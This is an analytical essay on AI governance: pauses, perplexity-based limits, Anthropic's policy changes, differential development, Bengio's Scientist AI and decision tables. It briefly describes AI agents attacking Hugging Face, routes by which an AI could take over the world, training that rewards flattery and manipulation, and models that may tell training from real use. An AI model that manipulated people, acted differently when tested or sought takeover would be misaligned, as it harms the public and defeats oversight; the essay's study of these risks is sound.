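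Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they could monitor and understand their models better, and more limits would follow. The milestone for moving past the first limit might be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman supported the idea. Pachocki did not propose a number or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not settle who would verify that developers had reached the milestone.

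He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

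Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their per-token scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 130. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, the models score 1.0 and 0.65, and only the second appears to have crossed the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this distortion, but it would miss abilities that a model gains after pretraining, which can grow while the loss stays the same. Pachocki wants other measurements as well, partly for this reason.

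### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

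This resembles authorisation under REACH, since developers could not proceed until they met a burden of proof. It is narrower than a ban on AI because companies could keep selling and improving many existing products. Inspectors would still have to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded, which would probably require a limit on something measurable, such as computing power or Pachocki's perplexity.

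The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. Somebody has to decide when scientists agree, and if consensus meant near unanimity, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely. In the lead pigments case, the EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem by allowing negligible doubts to remain. A law based on the Statement would need a comparable rule and a named body to apply it.

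Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The first two reasons concern the harm a ban might do. The third is the point in dispute, and the Statement's signatories want scientific agreement on it before anyone proceeds.

### What a pause can make worse

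A careful developer that pauses may lose its lead to a careless one. Suppose its own system has a chance r of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would lower this to r′. A rival's system has a higher chance, R, and the pause gives the rival a chance q of taking the lead. If only the leader's system matters, pausing reduces the total risk when

(1 − q) × r′ + q × R < r,

or, rearranged,

q < (r − r′) / (R − r′).

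If r is 10 per cent, r′ is 6 per cent and R is 16 per cent (all invented figures), the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead is below 40 per cent. If the pause lowers the developer's own risk only to 9 per cent, that limit falls to about 14 per cent. In a close race, a pause is therefore hard to justify unless the developer uses it to reduce risk substantially, in which case it may be worth some loss of position.

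The conclusion depends largely on the assumption about the leader. If the rival will build a dangerous system whoever is ahead, the careful company's lead doesn't remove that danger, and a pause that makes the careful company's system safer still helps. Staying ahead protects people only if the leader uses its position to reduce the danger from others, for example by strengthening defences or persuading governments to act.

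The feared rival is often China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that US rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Amodei would add controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. These measures lower q, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

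Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next T years unless a catastrophe ended them all. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a delay and p′ the chance with one. A delay of t years then increases the expected benefit if

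p − p′ > (1 − p) × t / (T − t).

If T is 50 and p is 10 per cent, a year's delay has to lower the risk by more than 1.8 percentage points. Counting the lives a catastrophe would take, which this calculation omits, would strengthen the case for delay. But patients who die during the year get nothing in return, and Driesen thought that totals conceal this kind of concentrated loss.

Finally, progress may jump when a pause ends. If a company stops large training runs but keeps buying chips, its first run after the pause can be much larger than its last run before it. If its computing power doubles every six months, the first run after a year's pause would be four times as large. The company would skip the intermediate models that might have given a warning. Amodei's waiting period avoids much of this problem because it applies to each generation of models. After a longer pause, regulators could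 require developers to resume with small runs and pass a test before each increase. This is close to what OpenAI did in August and to Pachocki's series of limits.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. This commitment did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic removed it from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

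The inequality provides an argument for the change. If a company has a long lead, q is small and a pause has little downside. Without a lead, q may be so large that a pause increases the danger, and a company that had promised to pause regardless would have to break its promise or make things worse.

Companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when people most need it. The condition also leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead. Tech Trenches made a related complaint about a later pledge, under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did. It argued that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down.

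Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind such conditions. Anthropic says it stays at the frontier so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this also pushes others to go faster, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Amodei partly accepts the first point, writing that being ahead accelerates the field, but he replies that rivals do copy good practices because they compete for recruits who care about such practices.

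Anthropic's next step doesn't neatly fit either side's prediction. It delayed pretraining by at least six weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, even though American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Earlier in the year it had held back another model, Mythos, from February to June, and he estimated that it gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. So a company can withstand some delay on its own. But Anthropic chose the length of both delays, and neither shows whether it would stop for a year while OpenAI continued.

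If each company will pause only when the others do, all racing and all pausing can both be stable, because no company gains by changing course alone. A promise to pause first can help them move from racing to pausing, but only if the others can verify it and expect to follow. Amodei's embedded evaluators would verify it. A law would remove the need to trust competitors, which may be why Amodei now asks for one.

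### The precautionary principle in the debate over AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start with the size of the possible harm and scientists' disagreement about its probability, which experts generally accept is above zero. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so this uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which can require a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

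The last step matters because it bases the duty on law that many states have already accepted. The middle step is easier to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content. The first step is also insufficient, because slowing AI carries a risk above zero too, if only because a less careful state might take the lead. A duty triggered by any such risk would therefore run into the paralysis objection.

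Their position would be stronger with a higher threshold. In the *Pfizer* case, an EU court allowed precaution against uncertain risks but not purely hypothetical ones. The Hugging Face incident makes it difficult to call uncontrolled groups of attacking agents hypothetical, as a sceptic could have done before 2026, but it caused little damage and is much weaker evidence about extinction. A duty to regulate would rule out doing nothing, but a government could meet it either with evaluators and waiting periods or with a ban.

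Opposition to precaution in AI predates these measures. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that most innovations do more good than harm, so governments should generally let them go ahead and deal with problems as they arise. That was a reasonable view of many products of the time, such as software that recommends films or sorts job applications, whose faults a company can correct later. It gives much less guidance about a harm that nobody could undo, because it relies on fixing problems after they appear.

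### Starting light when failure may be permanent

The least-burden rule suggests starting with the lightest plausible measure and moving up if it fails. This works when failures are small enough to learn from. Suppose that a measure's failure has a chance f of being a catastrophe instead of a warning, and that only the mth measure on the ladder is strong enough. A government that starts at the bottom must survive m − 1 failures, so its chance of catastrophe on the way is

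1 − (1 − f)^(m − 1).

If the fifth measure is the first adequate one, the chance is about 0.4 per cent when f is 0.1 per cent and almost 19 per cent when f is 5 per cent. No one knows f for advanced AI, and it probably rises as models become more capable. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July could take over much of the internet.

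Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing down isn't enough when the driver has no idea where the edge is. The analogy is persuasive for a single car, but with several cars it supports an agreement that they all stop more strongly than it supports one driver stopping alone. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which people who expect to die of a disease that AI might help cure may dispute.

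Governments can start with light measures and move to stricter ones on evidence of risk, before the lighter ones fail. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had a dangerous capability, without waiting for it to attack anyone. A law could set such triggers in advance. It could, for example, lengthen a waiting period once agents complete a stated share of research tasks alone, or halt larger runs once monitors stop detecting planted misbehaviour. The regulator would then not have to analyse every lighter measure and prove it inadequate, as the EPA had to with asbestos.

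Triggers help only if the heavier measure is ready to use. The two years the EPA normally has to finish a chemical rule would be too long under Amodei's forecast. Inspectors, ways to measure large training runs and an agreed procedure for stopping them would take time to set up, but they would restrict almost nobody until someone used them. A government unsure how dangerous AI is could therefore impose light restrictions now while building the means to enforce heavy ones. If it believed that the next failure could easily be one it couldn't recover from, it would have to start with heavier restrictions.

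## Differential development and safer designs as substitutes

Pauses and limits on release change when an AI system arrives and who can use it. Anyone who asks O'Brien's question, whether the harm is necessary, also has to consider building something else. Funders can speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers. Developers can design systems that lack a dangerous property, such as pursuing goals of their own.

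### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential development means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), starting from the weakness of bans. He thought governments probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a few illegal tonnes do little damage, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment after a single escape.

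Bostrom argued that people have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and advance beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while holding back biological weapons as long as possible.

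His concern was the period of vulnerability between a danger and an adequate defence. If the danger arrives in year D and the defence in year F, people are exposed for F − D years. A project that brings the defence forward by a years, and the danger forward by b years as a side effect, changes the exposure to

(F − D) − (a − b),

so it helps if a is greater than b. Suppose the danger is due in four years and the defence in six. A project that brings the defence forward by 18 months and the danger by six months would cut the exposure from two years to one. Delaying the danger by a year would do the same, but only if the delay didn't hold up the defence as well.

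Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguished three kinds of technology that deserve priority. They modelled the principle on how governments have favoured low-emission technologies to limit climate change. The other examples in this table are illustrations.

| Kind | What it does | In climate policy | In AI |
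|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Makes the risky technology itself less harmful | Carbon capture at a coal plant | A monitor that stops an agent when it strays from its task |
| Defensive technology | Protects people from the harm, whoever causes it | A sea wall | Software repairs that keep out any attacker |
| Substitute technology | Provides the benefit in a less risky way | A wind farm | A system that answers questions but doesn't act |

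Alternatives assessment in chemicals policy is mostly a search for substitutes. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al 2024), the peer-reviewed version of a paper on differential development, gave that approach a new name and mentioned halting risk-increasing technologies as well as delaying them.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, added the political condition that defensive technologies shouldn't give central authorities more power, because those authorities may themselves be a source of danger. He considered three ways an AI system might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Defences against these include, respectively, secure software, air filtering with rapid vaccine production, and public tools for checking claims.

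Buterin had made a similar case a year earlier. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who said that these defences would be fine if the world had fifty years to build them, but that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, so somebody also had to slow it down. He partly agreed. He would start with legal liability for the harm AI does, and perhaps extend it to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, to give them a reason to secure their equipment.

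If liability wasn't enough, he would fit industrial AI chips with a lock that needs weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep the chips running. The bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. He expected the lock to burden developers little until someone used it. But he called both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so the defences would have to be ready by then.

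### Can anyone predict what research will do?

Differential development requires someone to judge which technologies reduce risk, and those judgements can later seem mistaken. CFCs, for example, were introduced as a safer refrigerant before they were found to damage the ozone layer. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, reasoning that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it early would help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. Many people who now worry about AI would instead slow it down.

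It can also be impossible to advance a technology's protective use without advancing its harmful one. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, which is why OpenAI restricted those functions in Astra. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably makes them safer, but it also makes them easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more capable systems.

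Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their principle depends on people being able to foresee the effects of technologies and influence their timing, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable". They also argue that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are easier to see. For example, wind and solar power are worth promoting even though coal has been in use for centuries. This argument is weaker for AI, where a sufficiently bad failure might leave no later stage in which to apply the principle.

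Other replies carry over better. Funders only have to predict whether a project advances the defence more than the danger, not dates. They can also start with defences that don't depend on a particular forecast. Air filters would slow an engineered virus, but they also slow influenza, so they do some good even if nobody ever builds the virus. Chisholm and Clarke recommended such "dual purpose" measures.

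When a tool can be used for both attack and defence, its owner can give defenders access first. This gives them time to repair software, although the repairs help only those who install them. Companies and governments already choose which research to fund. If they refuse to consider risk in those choices because it is hard to predict, commercial demand will determine the order in which technologies are developed, even though demand is no better a guide to risk.

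### What Scientist AI would predict

Engineers can make a chosen process safer or reconsider the choice. According to *Value Conflicts in Designing for Safety*, inherent safety principles are better suited to the first task because they take some initial decisions as given. The safe-by-design approach is better suited to rethinking those decisions, for example by looking for an alternative to a highly toxic chemical. Most controls on AI agents keep the agent and add protection around it.

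In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that the precautionary principle applies to AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals, because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They concluded that the world needs "safer, yet still useful, alternatives" to agents, and proposed one called Scientist AI. How much agency a system has depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and the range of actions open to it. Bengio and colleagues want to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two.

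A user would give Scientist AI a statement and some context, and it would return the probability that the statement is true. The statement could be "this drug lowers blood pressure in people over sixty" or "this command will delete the hospital's records". The designers want this probability to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting estimate with all the evidence in the training data.

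The evidence includes a great deal of human writing, and much of it is false or self-interested. A conventional language model learns to continue such text. Scientist AI would instead learn from a record that a certain person made a certain claim, and would treat the truth of the claim as a separate, unknown fact. Suppose that a forum post says a herb cures migraine. If the starting probability is 10 per cent, and people post such claims three times as often about herbs that work as about herbs that don't, the probability rises to

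(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25 per cent.

The post counts as evidence but doesn't settle the matter.

### Why it is meant to have no goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in present systems to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate people, including people who lie, compete and try to survive. Developers then reward the answers that users like, which can favour flattery and manipulation over the truth. The result may be what the paper calls implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

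The Scientist AI proposal is meant to address the problem of imitation by separating claims from facts. For the reward problem, it proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing that happens after the system gives an answer can affect how developers train or select it. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. Depositors may panic and cause the bank to fail if the system predicts failure, but stay calm and keep it afloat if the system predicts survival. Since either forecast could make itself come true, a system rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to choose the one that is easier to bring about. Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of past data, so it could gain nothing by changing the world.

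In the 2026 design, separate computer code called a scaffold chooses between the two forecasts of the bank's future, using written rules that people can inspect. The scaffold also handles anything else that involves acting, such as searching the web. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had suggested another remedy, which was to ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where its forecasts affected nothing.

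They foresaw three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit. Researchers could use it to study how to build still more capable AI safely, a task they considered particularly dangerous to give to agents.

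### Results to date

The main result so far is a mathematical argument in the 2026 paper. It sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still be too likely to cause serious harm behind its guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 50, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 20,000.

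Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them. C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. R should be small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰, which is negligible. But that calculation assumes the underestimates are independent. If a single false belief caused all 20, the chance would be close to 10 per cent. The theorem allows for this, but R would be larger and its assurance would be weaker.

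The paper also has more obvious gaps. It states what the method for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors working together. Safety also depends on the data, because even a perfect predictor would underestimate a hazard if the data contained too little evidence of it.

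Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero described the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and said it had proposed experiments to test those assumptions. It also claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper's claim is more qualified, because competitive performance depends on further assumptions that the safety theorem doesn't cover.

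LawZero has published experiments as well, though on conventional language models. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb a model in similar ways, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. That matters to anyone who relies on tests of an AI system, but the experiments are not evidence that Scientist AI works.

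LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). The Canadian and German governments have since promised it 300 million Canadian dollars (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Nobody can yet compare a working Scientist AI with the agents it might replace.

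### Narrow systems and tools

Developers can restrict agency without waiting for a new kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues mention limiting a system's knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, and limiting how far ahead it can plan. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, but it is useful to biologists. Buterin similarly wants developers to build tools instead of highly autonomous agents. He compares a good tool to a powered suit for the mind that keeps responding to what its wearer wants.

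Critics reply that agents will outperform tools, because having a person approve each step slows the work. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the AI takes one minute for each, and approval takes two. The agent finishes in 100 minutes and the supervised tool in 300, three times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the agent needs 10 minutes and the tool 210, which is 21 times as long. A company can therefore gain more by removing the person as the AI improves.

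Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. They write that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can stop it. They hope governments would be more willing to restrict dangerous AI if there were a safe way to get many of the same benefits. This is plausible where the benefit is knowledge, such as which molecule to test next, but less so where people need the system to act, for instance to defend a network against an attack that unfolds in seconds.

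Someone could also misuse a predictor as an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that preventing it will require security measures and laws. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

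### Asking the chemicals questions

An assessor replacing a chemical would ask whether the substitute performs the same function, whether it is feasible, and whether it looks safer only because people have tested it less. The same questions help sort these proposals.

| Option | Same function as an agent? | Feasible? | How well tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | In one field | Yes, in some fields | Often well, in its own field |
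| Tool that needs approval for each step | Mostly, but more slowly | Yes, while approval is cheap | Fairly well, though people may approve without checking |
| Scientist AI for research | Where people need predictions or hypotheses | Not yet shown | Hardly at all |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | No, the agent still does the work | Depends on speed and false alarms | Hardly at all |
| Defensive technology | No, it only limits the harm | Varies | Varies, from old methods such as air filters to new ones |

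Whether a narrow system can substitute for an agent depends on how someone states the need. If a company says it needs a system that can do any office job without supervision, only an agent will qualify, just as only one city qualified for an airport project defined as a cargo hub in Toledo. If a hospital says it needs to find cancers earlier, a narrow system may be enough. Much of the demand for agents is probably for specific needs like the hospital's, but some companies do want to replace a whole job.

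The guardrail's feasibility depends on how often it stops harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would stop 99 of the 100 harmful actions but also 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the actions it stopped would be harmless. A bank might accept this for large transfers, but a programmer whose agent halted about every hundred steps would be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

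Scientist AI's case is weakest on testing. Agents have a record of known failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. Scientist AI has no such record, but that may only reflect a lack of testing, as it did for bisphenol S when manufacturers began putting it in receipts. Bengio and colleagues do have a further reason to expect safety, because their design removes the features of training that they think cause the trouble. But this is a prediction from the design, like an estimate of a chemical's hazards from its structure, and it deserves similarly low confidence. A working predictor should therefore go through the kinds of tests that exposed the agents' failures before anyone rates it as safer.

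### The search for less discriminatory algorithms

American discrimination law already gives courts a reason to compare one algorithm with another. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rejected job applicant can challenge a hiring practice by showing that it excludes a much larger share of one protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, than of others. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. As in the trade test, the challenger has to name the alternative.

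Congress wrote this test into the main employment discrimination law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Applicants could still sue, because the order did not repeal the statute, but they could expect less help from the government. An applicant suing alone can rarely inspect an employer's software, let alone build a fairer version of it.

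Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examined what such a search can establish. They found that formal definitions are inadequate when nobody tests the competing models on "held-out" data, meaning cases the developers did not use to build them. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. A model that memorises who repaid and treats both groups equally on those records would look perfectly accurate and fair, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They conclude that a purely numerical definition isn't enough and that the law also needs a standard of reasonableness.

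They also identified mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for a better model, but gave evidence that these limits are "weak" in a formal sense. If they are right, a firm isn't excused from searching merely because the problem is hard in theory.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) contains a stricter definition of an alternative and a statistical test. An alternative qualifies only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. This dominance standard resembles the "threshold of zero" for lost performance that the EU's highest court rejected in the lead pigments case. A model that misjudged 10.1 per cent of applicants instead of 10 per cent would fail, even if it halved the gap between the groups. Such a model might well meet an employer's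 or lender's needs.

The test starts from the hypothesis that no better alternative exists and rejects it only if the data are strong enough, so the existing algorithm tends to pass when data are scarce. Lenders often lack data because they learn whether people repay only by lending to them, so they know least about the applicants they reject. A legislator who wanted firms to bear the burden of proof could start from the hypothesis that a better alternative does exist.

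These methods work because a firm makes thousands of similar decisions and soon sees how many were wrong. Nobody can use this kind of feedback to estimate how often advanced AI causes catastrophes, so anyone comparing AI policies has to rely on scenarios.

### Four options under three scenarios

A government could let developers continue as they are, slow them all down, redirect research towards safety and defence while agents keep improving, or require safer designs such as narrow systems and non-agentic predictors. It could also combine these policies. Bengio, for instance, wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems while LawZero works on its alternative, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The table lists each policy separately to show what it contributes.

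In one scenario, today's methods are enough to control very capable agents. In another, researchers can learn to control them but need several more years. In the third, nobody finds a way to control them. The figures are all invented and measure losses, including missed benefits, from 0 for the best outcome to 100 for a catastrophe. The example first assumes that every developer in the world follows the same policy.

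| Policy | Control is easy | Control takes time | Control fails | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Slow | 15 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Redirect research | 5 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Safer design | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Slowing down works best if researchers only need time, but if control fails, it mostly postpones the damage. Redirecting research sacrifices little and leaves people better defended. Safer designs lack many of the benefits of agents and still result in a loss of 40 if control fails, because somebody may turn a predictor into an agent or the design may have a hidden flaw.

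Maximin, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, favours the safer design. Minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best one in each scenario, favours redirecting research, because with the safer design people would miss out on so much if agents turned out to be easy to control.

Now suppose that rival developers abroad ignore the policy and continue as before, and that half of the outcome depends on them. The losses from slowing down and from safer designs then move halfway from their old values to the losses from continuing. The losses from redirected research stay the same, assuming its defences also work against the rivals' agents.

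| Policy | Control is easy | Control takes time | Control fails | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Slow | 7.5 | 35 | 85 | 85 | 35 |
| Redirect research | 5 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Safer design | 15 | 45 | 70 | 70 | 20 |

The ranking no longer holds, because both rules now favour redirecting research, which does better than both slowing down and the safer design in all three scenarios. This can happen even when the rivals have less than half the influence. If their share is k, the worst loss from the safer design is 40 + 60k, which exceeds 50 when k is above one-sixth.

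But the change comes entirely from the assumption about defences. If redirected research protected people only from the developers who took part, its losses would also move halfway towards those of continuing, to 2.5, 45 and 75. Every regret in the first table would then halve, and both rules would rank the policies as they did at the start.

Repaired software and filtered air protect people from anyone's agents, but a monitor inside one company's systems doesn't protect them from the agents of a rival that hasn't installed it. Which research a government should fund therefore depends on whether it expects rivals to cooperate. If it does, it can reasonably put its money into monitors and safer designs, but otherwise it should spend more on defences that work without their consent.
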